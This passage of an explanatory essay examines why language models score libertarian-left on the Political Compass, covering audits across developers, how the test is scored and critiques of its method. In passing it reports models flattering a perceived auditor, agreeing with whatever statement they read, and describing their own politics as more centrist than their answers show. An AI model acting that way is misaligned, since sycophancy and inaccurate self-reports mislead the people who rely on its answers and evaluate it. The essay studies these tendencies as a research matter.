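# Why language models cluster in the libertarian-left quadrant of the Political Compass, and what the similarity across AI developers implies

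## The Political Compass test and how a language model takes it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, tend to give similar answers to political questions. Researchers often measure this with the Political Compass test, an online questionnaire that places a respondent on a map with an economic axis and a social axis. Nearly all recent models from American, European and Chinese developers fall in the libertarian-left quarter, which is left of centre on the economy and favours personal freedom in social matters. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, an independent audit of 26 models using a fixed procedure, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found 96.3% of them there. How much this figure means depends a good deal on how the questionnaire works and how a model fills it in.

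### The questionnaire

The political journalist Wayne Brittenden set up the website that hosts the test. Its makers say on The Political Compass that they started the project in 2001 because they were dissatisfied with the single line from left to right. They argue that the line works for economics but is misleading about social attitudes. Their example is France's National Front, which commentators call far right although its economic policies have at times been to the left of the French Socialist Party's. So they kept left and right for economics and added a vertical scale, from libertarian to authoritarian, for social attitudes. The Political Compass credits the psychoanalyst Wilhelm Reich, the psychologist Hans Eysenck and the philosopher Theodor Adorno with the groundwork.

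The Political Compass test has 62 one-sentence statements. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues count seven on the respondent's country and the world, 14 on the economy, 18 on personal social values, 12 on wider society, five on religion and six on sex. Respondents can strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree with each statement, but there is no neutral option. The test gives two scores between −10 and +10, where a negative number means left on one and libertarian on the other. "Libertarian" here refers to personal freedom, so somebody who wants high taxes and legal cannabis counts as libertarian.

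The two axes divide the map into four quadrants. The authoritarian left, at the top left, combines a state-run economy with obedience to authority. The test's makers give North Korea as an example. A respondent here might agree that nobody should buy or sell land, and that a one-party state usefully avoids the delays of democratic argument. The authoritarian right combines free markets with tight social control, and the makers place Singapore there. Its typical respondent thinks that discipline is the main thing a child has to learn, and that a company's only social responsibility is to make a profit for its shareholders. People on the libertarian right want the state to leave both the market and the individual alone, and would agree that freer markets make people freer. The libertarian left, at the bottom left, combines a regulated or shared economy with freedom in private life. Its typical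 respondent thinks that companies will not protect the environment unless the law makes them, and that possessing marijuana for personal use should not be a crime.

### From answers to a coordinate

The makers do not publish their scoring formula. Its general form is a weighted sum, in which each answer raises or lowers a score and some statements count more than others. In a toy version with four statements and invented weights, "strongly disagree" counts as −2, "disagree" as −1, "agree" as +1 and "strongly agree" as +2, and each answer contributes that number times the statement's weight. A positive weight means that agreeing moves the respondent toward the right or toward authority.

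| Statement, paraphrased | Axis | Weight | Answer | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rich pay too much tax | economic | +3 | disagree (−1) | −3 |
| Companies protect the environment only if the law makes them | economic | −2 | strongly agree (+2) | −4 |
| Discipline is the main thing a child has to learn | social | +4 | disagree (−1) | −4 |
| Possessing marijuana for personal use should not be a crime | social | −1 | agree (+1) | −1 |

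The economic score is −3 − 4 = −7 and the social score is −4 − 1 = −5, which puts this respondent well inside the libertarian left. If the answer on discipline changed from "disagree" to "agree", its contribution would go from −4 to +4, and the social score would become +3, moving the respondent into the authoritarian left. Reversing the answer on marijuana would move the score by only two points. Because the scale has no zero, a respondent without a view on child-rearing still has to move the score one way or the other.

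With 62 statements, a single answer matters much less. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reconstructs the scoring weights from the coordinates the official site returned for 372 randomly generated answer sheets. It estimates that 18 statements affect the economic axis and 43 the social axis; an earlier attempt by another group arrived at 17 and 45. Changing an answer from one extreme to the other moves the coordinate by an average of 1.11 points for an economic statement and 0.47 for a social one. A respondent at −4 on the economic axis would therefore have to make about four such changes to reach the centre, and one at −4 on the social axis about nine. Random answers also scatter about 1.6 times as widely on the economic axis as on the social axis.

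The test remains popular with AI researchers, although critics have complained for years about its vague wording and libertarian slant. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual reason for using it, which is that a fixed format lets researchers compare many models on the same terms, even though it loses much of what a model might say.

Several studies add other questionnaires as a check. 8Values has 70 statements and four axes for economic, diplomatic, civil and societal views. SapplyValues has 46 statements and three axes, and it scores attitudes to state authority separately from cultural progressivism, which the Political Compass combines into one social scale. Voting advice applications instead compare a voter's answers with the positions of parties or candidates before an election. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat and the Dutch StemWijzer appear most often in the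 early research, and both allow a neutral answer.

### Putting a model through the test

A developer first trains a language model to predict how a text continues. The resulting base model is poor at answering questions, because it may respond to a question with more questions. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. *The political ideology of conversational AI* (Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte, 2023) describes three steps in this process for ChatGPT. First, human trainers wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate. Next, the developer used people's rankings of alternative answers to train a second model, which scores the quality of a reply. Finally, the developer adjusted the chatbot so that its replies earned higher scores. Because people's judgements about what makes a good answer enter at the first two steps, researchers who find a lean (a consistent tendency of the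 answers toward one political side, whatever its cause) want to know whether it was already there in the base model.

Röttger and colleagues break the usual prompt into a question asking for the model's opinion, the statement, the four options and a line that forces a choice. Without that line, many models reply that, as AIs, they have no opinions. Hartmann and colleagues told ChatGPT that it could answer only with one of the four phrases. Maxim Lott, a television producer whose site Tracking AI tests chatbots every day, allows two to five sentences of justification but asks for the choice in bold. A standard prompt doesn't tell the model to play a role or describe the user, and the model's position on the compass under these conditions is its default position.

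The later steps vary between studies. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 questionnaires to 24 conversational models and put every statement in a fresh conversation, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. His script added neutral wording before and after each statement, picked at random from 18 openings and 28 closings. A separate model matched each reply to one of the permitted answers, and it agreed with Rozado's own reading on 93% of a sample of replies from the conversational models. When a reply was unusable, the script resubmitted the statement up to ten times. After that it left the item blank or, on tests that accept no blanks, chose an answer at random, which happened for 105 of 96,240 items. Lott also asks up to ten times, but then uses the chatbot's most recent earlier answer.

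Researchers can enter the completed answer sheet on the official website to get the coordinates. Sakhawat and colleagues did this for all three of their questionnaires, so their models were scored exactly as human visitors are. A chatbot's choice of words is partly random, and the same model may agree with a statement in one run and strongly agree in the next. Rozado therefore ran every test ten times per model and averaged the results, as did Sakhawat and colleagues. One dot on a published map usually summarises several hundred answers.

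Base models often fail to give usable answers to the test. Rozado got unusable replies 42% of the time from five base models, compared with 11% from the conversational models, and his automated classifier agreed with his own reading of only 56% of the sampled replies. The base models' scores fall near the centre of the map, but this is weak evidence of centrist politics because incoherent answers would also cancel out to roughly the centre. In Rozado's later *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), three methods that do not use such questionnaires showed a very mild left lean in base models.

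### The first studies

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Rozado wrote about its politics on his blog the following month. Hartmann and colleagues followed in January 2023 with three preregistered experiments. They report 630 political statements, a count that includes repetitions. The original 130 comprise 38 statements from the German Wahl-O-Mat, 30 from the StemWijzer and 62 from the Political Compass. The other 500 come from five altered rounds of the Wahl-O-Mat and Political Compass statements.

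ChatGPT landed in the libertarian-left quadrant. On Germany's Wahl-O-Mat for the 2021 federal election, it agreed most with the Greens, at 72.4%, followed by the Socialists at 67.1%, and least with the Nationalists, at 38.2%. The Dutch Greens also came first on the StemWijzer. The Greens won 14.8% of the vote in Germany and 5.2% in the Netherlands that year, so ChatGPT agreed most with a fairly small party in each country. The German Liberals and Conservatives both scored 55.3%, only six or seven of the Wahl-O-Mat's 38 statements behind the Greens. ChatGPT sided with those two parties in opposing a general motorway speed limit and in keeping the constitutional limit on public debt.

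Hartmann and colleagues also repeated the German questions unchanged, reversed their order, made them more polite, negated them and translated them into Spanish. The Greens came first every time, though they tied with the Socialists in three of the five rounds. ChatGPT also stayed in the same quadrant of the Political Compass, though Röttger and colleagues point out that it looked substantially more centrist when the statements were negated.

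A few months later a second study drew a very different map. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, tested 14 models and their variants, most of them older than ChatGPT, and found them in all four quadrants. Many of these models could not hold a conversation. Google's BERT, for example, fills gaps in a text, so the researchers gave it a statement followed by "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probability of words like "agree" with that of words like "oppose". For models that write continuous text they collected free responses and had another program judge whether each one agreed. BERT and its relatives came out more authoritarian than the GPT series, perhaps because books had made up more of their training text and web pages less. Even two sizes of GPT-3 disagreed: the larger one accepted that a mother's first duty is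 to the home, and the smaller one called this untrue. (Feng and colleagues went on to shift models across the map by training them further on partisan text.)

However, the models were spread mostly along the social axis, where they lay 2.97 points from the centre on average, compared with only 0.87 on the economic axis. Reversing one economic answer could have moved many of them across the line between left and right, going by the weights in *Navigating the digital spectrum*. Rozado objects that the sample mixed outdated models like BERT with only a few of the GPT type. That seems fair, and it also makes the contrast with today's cluster hard to interpret, because the newer models differ from the older ones in training text, post-training and how researchers question them.

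For a while after that, talk of "AI bias" rested on narrow evidence. When Röttger and colleagues reviewed the field in February 2024, they found 12 studies that had used the Political Compass on language models. All 12 tested some version of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and only five tested any other model. Researchers could not properly study homogeneity, the similarity of political positions across models, until they tested many developers' models side by side.

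### Degrees of homogeneity

Two models in the same quadrant can be further apart than two models in opposite quadrants, so a count of models per quadrant doesn't measure how similar they are. A model at (−1, −1) and a model at (−9, −9) are both on the libertarian left, but they are 11.3 points apart. The first is only 2.8 points from a model at (1, 1), which is on the authoritarian right.

Distance between models is a stricter measure, but it can also miss disagreement, because different answers can add up to the same score. In the toy test, a respondent who disagrees with both economic statements scores −3 + 2 = −1. Another, who agrees that the rich pay too much tax and strongly agrees that companies need the force of law, scores 3 − 4 = −1. The two have the same economic score even though they took opposite sides on both statements.

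The strictest form of similarity is giving the same answer to each statement. Researchers can detect it only by comparing the answer sheets, and most published maps show only coordinates. Rival chatbots whose dots are close together on the map could still tell a voter different things about rent control.

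## Questionnaire surveys: the quadrant models occupy and the ones that stand empty

Sakhawat and colleagues published the coordinates of all 26 models in their audit, so anyone can check how tightly the models cluster. They released the audit in January 2026 and revised it in March. The models come from 14 developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the United States, Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada and five Chinese companies. Nearly all the models date from 2024 and 2025, and several of the developers have since released much stronger models.

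Each model took the Political Compass test, SapplyValues and 8Values ten times, for a total of 780 completed questionnaires. The Political Compass prompt presented the test as standardised, intended for academic research and not about the model's personal beliefs, and it allowed only a code for one of the four answers as a reply. SapplyValues and 8Values have a neutral option, but the prompt allowed it only for statements the model could not judge. The coordinates therefore reflect the answers models give when they have very little room to hedge.

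### Positions on the map

On average, 25 of the 26 models fell in the libertarian-left quadrant and none fell in either right-hand quadrant. The remaining model, Cohere's Command R, was just inside the authoritarian left, averaging −1.4 on the economic axis and +0.6 on the social axis. Its social score had a standard deviation of 0.8 points across the ten runs, so some single runs probably fell on the libertarian side.

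The headline figure of 96.3% should be 96.2% (25 of 26 models), as the quadrant table in the March revision correctly shows. The revision also reports a second round, in which Sakhawat and colleagues tested different prompt wordings on seven models. One of them, Grok 4.1 Fast from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored +3.0 and −5.6, well inside the libertarian right. Across both rounds, 31 of 33 placements are on the libertarian left, with four models counted twice (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Medium and Qwen3 235B). The claim that no model occupies the right half of the map therefore holds only for the first 26 models.

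| Model | Developer | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | −6.5 | −7.8 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | −5.4 | −6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | −4.6 | −5.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | −4.2 | −4.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | −4.1 | −4.1 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | Mistral | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | IBM | −1.9 | −1.4 |
| Command R | Cohere | −1.4 | +0.6 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | −0.4 | −5.8 |
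| Grok 4.1 Fast (second round) | xAI | +3.0 | −5.6 |

Most of the first 26 models are close together as well as in the same quadrant. Their average position is about (−3.7, −4.3), and 19 of them lie within two points of it on a map 20 points wide. Llama 4 Maverick, an American model, and DeepSeek V3, a Chinese one, are less than a tenth of a point apart.

The rest are more scattered. IBM's Granite and Gemini 2.5 Pro both count as libertarian left, but they are about eight points apart. Granite is only two points from Command R, which is outside that quadrant. Grok 4 is half a point from the line between left and right.

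Eight of the 26 models come from OpenAI, four from Meta and three from Google. Models from one developer probably share much of their training, so it would also be a mistake to treat all 26 as independent observations. In the first round, 13 of the 14 developers had all their models in the quadrant, with Cohere the exception. Including the second round makes xAI an exception too and reduces the count to 12. That is still a striking concentration, but it rests on fewer separate cases than the percentage suggests.

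### What the variance result means

Sakhawat and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between models, and how much from one model answering differently each time. On the economic axis there are 260 scores, ten for each of 26 models. Their total variation has two parts: the models' averages differ from one another, and each model's ten runs differ from its own average. The statistic they use, eta squared, is the share that belongs to the differences between models:

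η² = variation between models ÷ (variation between models + variation within models)

Reliability across repeated runs is 0.899 on the economic axis of the Political Compass and 0.955 on the social axis. The lowest value across all nine axes of the three questionnaires is 0.877. Another run with the same prompt would therefore put a model close to its earlier position on the map. Claude Sonnet 4 got the same economic score in all ten runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Command R varied the most, with a spread of about one point.

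An η² of "over 90%" means that the models have distinct and repeatable positions. A reader could easily mistake it for a measure of how alike they are, especially since the paper reports it next to the clustering. Suppose one model scores −3.1, −3.0 and −2.9 in three runs and another scores −5.1, −5.0 and −4.9. The sum of squares is 6 between the models and 0.04 within them, so η² is 6 ÷ 6.04, or 0.99, and both models are on the left. Adding eight points to every score would put both on the right and leave η² unchanged, so only the coordinates can show whether models share a quadrant. If all 26 models had the same true position, the only variation left would be noise between runs, and η² would be around 0.1.

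The statistic also does not show where a position comes from. "Model identity" covers everything that distinguishes one model from another, including its training text, post-training and size. Sakhawat and colleagues call the positions "architectural traits" in their abstract, but this analysis does not separate a model's architecture from the way its developer trained it.

Because the first ten runs used an identical prompt, a second round tested whether rewording the instruction changed the results. The seven models answered each questionnaire under ten paraphrases of the instruction, adapted from Röttger and colleagues. The choice of paraphrase accounted for at most 2% of the variation on any axis, and none of its effects was statistically significant. Among the models in both rounds, Gemini 2.5 Flash moved by 1.2 points between rounds and Llama 4 Maverick by 0.7. This is good evidence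 that small changes to the instruction don't matter much. However, the statements and the forced choice stayed the same throughout, and critics of the test worry most about those parts of the procedure.

### The same models on two other questionnaires

The other two questionnaires support the "left" in "libertarian left" much better than the "libertarian". Twenty-five of the 26 models are economically left of centre on all three questionnaires. The exception is Grok 4, which is barely on the left on the Political Compass, on the right on SapplyValues (+1.5), and slightly on the market side on 8Values. With a different questionnaire, one model would have been in the right half of the map in the first round too.

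The "libertarian" half of the label is less well supported. On SapplyValues, which scores culture and authority separately, all 26 models are on the progressive side, but 21 are also mildly on the side of authority, with no score above 2.2. GPT-5, for example, scores −6.1 on the Political Compass's social axis, which looks strongly libertarian, but on SapplyValues it scores 5.2 for progressivism and 1.7 for authority. On 8Values, 23 models are on the side of liberty, most of them not far past the midpoint.

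I would not conclude from this that the models are secretly authoritarian, 

because the scores are small and the two questionnaires disagree about the direction. The safer description of the cluster is economically left and culturally progressive. Sakhawat and colleagues' own comparison points the same way, since the models' social scores on the Political Compass follow the cultural axis of SapplyValues and are almost unrelated to its authority axis.

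### Surveys before and after

Rozado found this clustering before this audit, in a 2024 study of 24 conversational models. On most of the 11 questionnaires he used, most of the models scored left of centre, and he described the result as "substantial political homogeneity". The sample included GPT-4, Gemini, Claude and an early Grok, as well as the openly available Llama 2 and Mistral models. Using 11 questionnaires made it less likely that the quirks of a single test had produced the result.

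In *New results of state of the art LLMs* (2025), Rozado repeated four of the questionnaires with newer models and again found them left of centre. According to Hein's Bangkok Post column *LLMs are left-leaning models* (2025), the five models were Grok 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. All five were in the libertarian-left quadrant, though Grok 3 scored slightly more conservative on one questionnaire, the Eysenck test. Sakhawat and colleagues later tested the other four and placed them in the same quadrant.

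In July 2026, Unslop.run, a small laboratory that develops tools for detecting AI-written text, gave the Political Compass to 16 newer models. *Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники* (Antipov, 2026), published on the Russian site SecurityLab, describes the experiment. The models included three versions of GPT, four Claude models, Grok 4.5, two Mistral models and four from Chinese developers. Each took the standard test 30 times. As a check, each took it another 30 times with the statements reversed, so that a claim that the rich pay too much tax became a claim that they pay too little. The laboratory also tried shuffling the order of the statements.

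Reversing the statements helps detect a model that tends to agree with whatever it reads. Such a model will agree both that the rich pay too much tax and that they pay too little, so its answers are weak evidence of its views on tax, and its score will shift when the wording is reversed. Fifteen of the 16 models stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant in every version of the test, well away from its borders. Scores varied by between 0.2 and 1.2 points across repeat runs. The first ChatGPT had looked noticeably more centrist when Hartmann and colleagues negated the statements, so the newer models seem less sensitive to reversed wording.

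The laboratory also asked the models where they would place themselves. Fifteen of the 16 chose a position closer to the economic centre than their test answers indicated, so a model's description of its own politics is a poor substitute for testing it.

The experimenter, who gives his name only as Viktor, warned that his work lacked full scientific rigour. A company that sells detection tools also benefits from the publicity, although it has no obvious stake in whether models lean left or right. Viktor's team reconstructed the test's secret scoring and found a possible flaw in the social axis, but it was too small to explain how far the models had moved in the libertarian direction. A more serious problem is that the team had no human answers for comparison, so it is hard to say how unusual it is for 15 out of 16 test-takers to land in the same quadrant.

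Two less formal sources report similar results. In *Surprise! These top AI bots are politically left wing*, Laidlaw (2026) reported in September on a map by a Danish systems engineer who calls himself Zapador and who ran each model at least five times. Laidlaw writes for Blaze Media, a conservative American outlet, and presents the map as proof that people can't trust AI with their political values. On the map, as in the other surveys, most of the models are well inside the libertarian left, and only versions of Grok stand apart.

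The other is a reader's comment under the LessWrong post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*. The commenter wrote that every model except one release of Grok scores left on the economic axis and on the left-coded side of the social axis. They added that GPT-5.6 is currently the furthest out and the older GPT-4o is among the most moderate. This is weak evidence, but the gap between OpenAI's models is plausible because Sakhawat and colleagues' audit found GPT-4o at −2.8 on the economic axis and GPT-5 at −5.4.

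Lott said on Tracking AI in 2023 that every major AI was economically left-wing and relatively libertarian on social matters. He named Claude as one of the most moderate models and Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, as one of the furthest left. That ordering has lasted surprisingly well over the years, even as developers have replaced the models. Sakhawat and colleagues placed both Gemini models they tested to the left of Claude Sonnet 4, Unslop.run found Gemini Flash well to the left of Claude Fable, and a version of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is furthest left on Zapador's map.

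### Grok, the recurring exception

Nearly every survey since 2025 has found Grok at the edge of the cluster or outside it. Grok 3 was usually the closest of Rozado's five models to the centre. Grok 4 was just left of the economic centre line in Sakhawat and colleagues' first round, and Grok 4.1 Fast was three points to the right of it in their second. On Zapador's map, Grok 4.3 is in the libertarian right, while Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 are on or near the centre line, with 4.6 the closest. These placements come from different prompts and different numbers of runs, so small differences between versions may mean little. Overall, Grok seems to have moved right across the centre line and then part of the way back, while staying libertarian on the social axis throughout.

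In Unslop.run's results, Grok 4.5's average economic score was slightly left of centre, but that average combined two distinct groups of runs. In about half of the runs, Grok favoured free markets and agreed that the rich pay too much tax. In the other half, it took the opposite positions, which placed it on the left with the other 15 models. Its answers were consistent within each run.

An average is misleading in a case like this. If a model scores +4 in half its runs and −5 in the other half, its mean is −0.5, a position it never takes. Zapador's map plots only averages, so the dot for Grok 4.5 near the centre line could be the average of two such sets of runs. If so, a user who asks Grok 4.5 about taxes might get a fairly firm answer from the left or the right, depending on the conversation.

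It is unclear why the runs split. The first few answers may have influenced the rest. Shuffling the order of statements only makes sense as a check if the model can see its earlier answers, which suggests that Unslop.run asked all 62 in one conversation. A model that happened to start with a pro-market answer might then have given later answers that were consistent with it. Putting each statement in a fresh conversation, as Rozado did in 2024, would test this. If the explanation is right, the two groups should disappear and each run should contain a mixture of left and right answers.

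Even Grok's right-leaning runs agreed with the other models on many statements. According to Antipov, all 16 models, including both groups of Grok's answers, rejected racial superiority and eugenics. They also supported adoption by same-sex couples, agreed that companies should face penalties for misleading the public, and doubted that corporations would protect the environment without regulation. Grok disagrees with the rest mainly about taxes and markets, so users can't count on it for an opposing view on every subject.

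### Refusals and deliberately conservative chatbots

*Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, a study by the American think tank the Brookings Institution, tested seven chatbots in autumn 2025. Five were mainstream (ChatGPT, Claude, Llama, Gemini and Grok), and two came from conservative social media companies (Gab's Arya and Truth Social's Truth Search). The researchers used Rozado's 2024 wording, asked every question three times in new chats and entered the most frequent answer. If a chatbot refused, they repeated the instruction to choose an answer, up to five times.

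Most of the chatbots answered after one or two reminders, but Gemini refused every time on the grounds that an AI has no political beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 usually answered and added context about the debate. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused far more often, and some of its answers included a note that the choice was arbitrary and made because the researchers insisted.

Sakhawat and colleagues got very different behaviour from Gemini. Instructed to return only a code, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed the test ten times and came out furthest from the centre of all 26 models. Brookings may have tested a different version in the chat window, so the comparison isn't clean. Still, a model's position on the compass can leave out a lot about how it behaves in ordinary use. Someone who uses Gemini normally may never see it take sides, even though it lands far to the left when a researcher allows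 only coded answers.

Truth Search is a conservative product, but it scored liberal on both axes of the Political Compass, a fairly conventional position for a chatbot. It cited only a handful of outlets, all of them conservative. Brookings attributes the score to Truth Search running on Perplexity, a mainstream AI search engine. Changing the sources a chatbot cites evidently did little to change its answers.

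Arya, Gab's chatbot, is the counterexample. It gave conservative answers to almost every question and was the most conservative of the seven on both axes, so it is the model in these surveys most likely to fall in the authoritarian right. It also landed in the most right-wing category on a separate Pew Research Center quiz. Gab moved Arya a long way to the right but didn't make it very dependable. It gave differing responses to 42.5% of the questions and sometimes scrambled the words of the answer.

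Grok had moved to the right on the Political Compass since Rozado's earlier test, and Brookings thinks later training is the most likely cause. But on the Pew quiz, Grok came out as an "establishment liberal". Some of that quiz's 16 questions are about the American parties, and a shift in answers about markets and government may not carry over to them. A claim that Grok is a right-wing model therefore needs to specify the test.

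### Default positions and reachable positions

All of these surveys try to measure models' default positions. Other studies test how far a model will move from its default when a user gives it a role or task that calls for a different view.

Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, applied the idea of the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable, to 28 models from eight developers. They drew out positions indirectly, through writing tasks based on the Political Compass statements, and recorded which views each model would express, which it stayed neutral on and which it refused to endorse. Many models started from economically left and socially liberal positions, as in the other surveys, but they differed a good deal in how wide a range of views they would express. Gemini models were generally the most willing to express other views, while DeepSeek models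 were very restrictive.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, the 2025 study that defended the fixed format of the test, had seven models take it as personas drawn from a public collection of 200,000 short descriptions of invented people. Larger models spread over more of the map than smaller ones. When the researchers added an explicit political label to the description, the models moved further with a right-wing authoritarian label than with a left-wing libertarian one.

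Some of that asymmetry could reflect where the models start rather than a hidden readiness to move right. A model that starts at −4 on both axes can move only six points on each toward the libertarian-left corner, but 14 toward the authoritarian-right one. If it followed both labels equally well, it would move much farther toward the authoritarian right. The study is better evidence that models can represent right-wing positions than that they prefer them.

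Developers can also change the default. Feng and colleagues did so with further training on partisan text, and Gab did so with a commercial product. Grok 4.5 reached two economic positions without being told to change sides. The right-hand quadrants are therefore empty, or nearly empty, only as default positions. Users can often get a libertarian-right or authoritarian-right answer, but they have to know to ask for one. Otherwise, a question about rent control or taxes gets the default answer.

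## Experiments on the test itself: what a score measures

The surveys produced similar results for models' default positions, but they used the same kind of questionnaire, so a flaw in it could produce the same cluster every time. Researchers can look for such flaws by changing one part of the procedure and repeating the test.

### Wording and forced choice

Röttger and colleagues made the first thorough case against the test in 2024. They first showed ten models each statement with its four options, without the instruction that forces a choice. Three of the four GPT models and a small open model called Zephyr never picked an option. Even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, picked one for only 75.8% of the statements. The researchers read 100 of the unusable replies. The model stressed that it could not express an opinion in 95 of them and argued both sides in 63. They argue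 that if a researcher has to force a model to take a side, the side it takes is poor evidence of its values.

They also varied how strongly the prompt pressed the model to answer. One version added that the researcher would lose their job if the model didn't answer, and another that their grandmother would die. Both versions of GPT-4 still gave hardly any valid answers, while the Llama 2 models, which had followed the milder instructions, stopped complying when the threats were added. Which models can be placed on the compass therefore depends partly on how the prompt presses them to answer.

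The next experiment changed only a word or two in the question, such as "view" for "opinion". GPT-3.5 scored (−1.5, −1.9) when the researchers asked how it "perceives" the statements and (−3.2, −4.4) when they told it to "state" its opinion. Those scores are about three points apart, farther than Joe Biden was from Donald Trump on the test makers' 2020 map. Depending on the wording, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements and Mistral 7B to 14. Yet both models stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant under all ten wordings, so the experiment casts much more doubt on the exact coordinates than on the quadrant.

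Finally, Röttger and colleagues asked the same two models to take a clear stance in free text, for example in a blog post. GPT-3.5 changed its majority answer on 19 statements and Mistral on 23, and every change was from agreeing to disagreeing. About two thirds of the changes on the economic axis were to the right, so the multiple-choice format may have exaggerated how far left these models lean on economics. Most changes on the social axis were in the libertarian direction.

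An imbalance in the test's statements explains the social shift. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, coded all 62 statements by hand. On the social axis, agreeing is the conservative or authoritarian answer to 25 statements and the liberal answer to only 10. A model that starts disagreeing more often, regardless of what the statements are about, will therefore move toward the libertarian end. The economic statements are almost balanced, at 11 to 10.

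*Navigating the digital spectrum*, published in September 2026, shows how large this effect could be. Under its reconstructed scoring, a model that strongly disagrees with every statement scores zero on the economic axis and 4.36 points from the centre on the social axis. The paper puts that social score on the authoritarian side, but the sign looks reversed, because agreement is the authoritarian answer to most of the social statements. In the same paper, an instruction to accept each statement's premise also moved social scores toward authority in all 12 chat set-ups. A model that always strongly disagrees should therefore score about (0, −4.4). The average social score in Sakhawat and colleagues' audit was −4.3, so a habit of disagreeing could in principle produce the whole "libertarian" half of the cluster, but not the "left" half. It also seems an unlikely explanation for recent models,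 since 15 of the 16 that Unslop.run tested stayed in the quadrant when it reversed the statements.

*Navigating the digital spectrum* mainly examined another habit, choosing an option because of its position or letter. Eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models took the test in 14 languages under 300 combinations of instructions and formats. The researchers rotated the options through four arrangements, reversing the order of the answers, the letters attached to them, or both. A model that always picks the first option then strongly disagrees in some arrangements and strongly agrees in others, so its average falls at the centre of the map.

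The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, landed near the centre. Its preferred answers pointed toward the libertarian left on 50% of the statements, the share expected by chance. The largest Gemma model reached 71% on the economic axis and 70% on the social axis, and the largest Qwen model reached 67% and 69%. In both families the share rose with size. The lean therefore persists under the rotation, and it appears in models that respond to what the statements mean. A small model at the centre may not be following the questions. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) used a simpler version of the same check, averaging two answer orders for GPT-4.1, and still found the model firmly in the libertarian-left quadrant.

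Small models are also unstable in other ways. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports on 2,693 completed tests from four open models with at most eight billion parameters. The wording of the prompt affected scores, as did further training, even on text with no political content, while settings that control how randomly a model picks its words had almost no effect. For Mistral, neutral training text shifted both scores significantly in all four tasks tested, just as political text did.

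People don't change their politics after reading mathematical formulae, so this result is hard to reconcile with treating the score as a measure of conviction. But Kamal and colleagues' tests show only that scores moved, not that models regularly leave the quadrant. With almost 700 questionnaires per model, even a small movement counts as statistically significant.

Newer and larger models seem steadier. In the second round of Sakhawat and colleagues' audit, the wording of the instruction explained less than 2% of the variation in scores. But that is a share of all the variation, including the large differences between models. The seven models in that round include Grok 4.1 Fast, which is far to the right of the others, so the effect of wording looks small by comparison. The figure also counts only wording effects that push all the models the same way. A more cautious upper limit is all the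 variation that differences between models leave unexplained, which on the Political Compass is still low, at 3.1% for the economic axis and 5.2% for the social axis.

Röttger and colleagues thought it plausible that later models would be more stable, and the evidence so far supports this. They also objected to forcing models to choose an answer. That objection is harder to address, because Sakhawat and colleagues forced a choice every time.

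### What the social axis measures

Sakhawat and colleagues also correlated models' scores on the Political Compass with scores on the two other questionnaires in their audit. A correlation near 1 means that models that score high on one scale also score high on the other, and a correlation near 0 means that the scales are unrelated. The economic axis of the Political Compass correlates at 0.921 with that of 8Values and at 0.906 with that of SapplyValues, so all three questionnaires evidently measure much the same thing.

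The social axis, however, correlates at 0.719 with cultural progressivism on SapplyValues, but at only 0.027 with attitudes to authority on the same questionnaire.

The statements suggest why, since most of those on the social axis concern child-rearing, sex, religion, punishment, race and even abstract art. Only a handful deal directly with state power, such as those on surveillance, civil liberties and one-party rule. Somebody who supports adoption by same-sex couples, legal cannabis and the rehabilitation of criminals will score as libertarian, even if they also want the government to police online speech and make vaccination compulsory, because the test has no statements on either. "Libertarian" may therefore be the wrong word for the models' position.

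However, the evidence for this is weaker than the two correlations suggest. The Political Compass's social axis also correlates at 0.74 with the liberty–authority axis of 8Values, so by this measure it does track attitudes to authority. The authority scale of SapplyValues is the outlier. It correlates slightly negatively with its counterpart in 8Values (−0.19) and at 0.40 to 0.55 with left-wing economic scores, so it may partly measure support for state intervention in the economy.

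The sample is also small. The significance levels that Sakhawat and colleagues report match a sample of 70, which could be seven models tested under ten wordings each. If so, the correlation of 0.719 rests on only seven separate models and falls short of the roughly 0.75 needed for statistical significance with that many cases. The abstract gives the correlation as −0.64, and Sakhawat and colleagues attribute the difference to aligning the scales. But reversing a scale changes only the sign of a correlation, so the two figures probably come from different sets of results.

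Results from a separate measure of authoritarian attitudes give some support to calling the models "libertarian". In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the F-scale, a set of 30 statements published by Adorno and his colleagues in 1950. Most of the models scored below the midpoint, on the non-authoritarian side, though their scores were higher in Mandarin than in English. The F-scale is not a fully independent check, because the makers of the Political Compass drew on Adorno's work and some statements on the two tests are very similar. One F-scale statement, for example, is that obedience and respect for authority are the most important virtues for children to learn. Models seem to reject strict discipline and obedience, but their attitude to state power is much less clear.

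### Who seems to be asking

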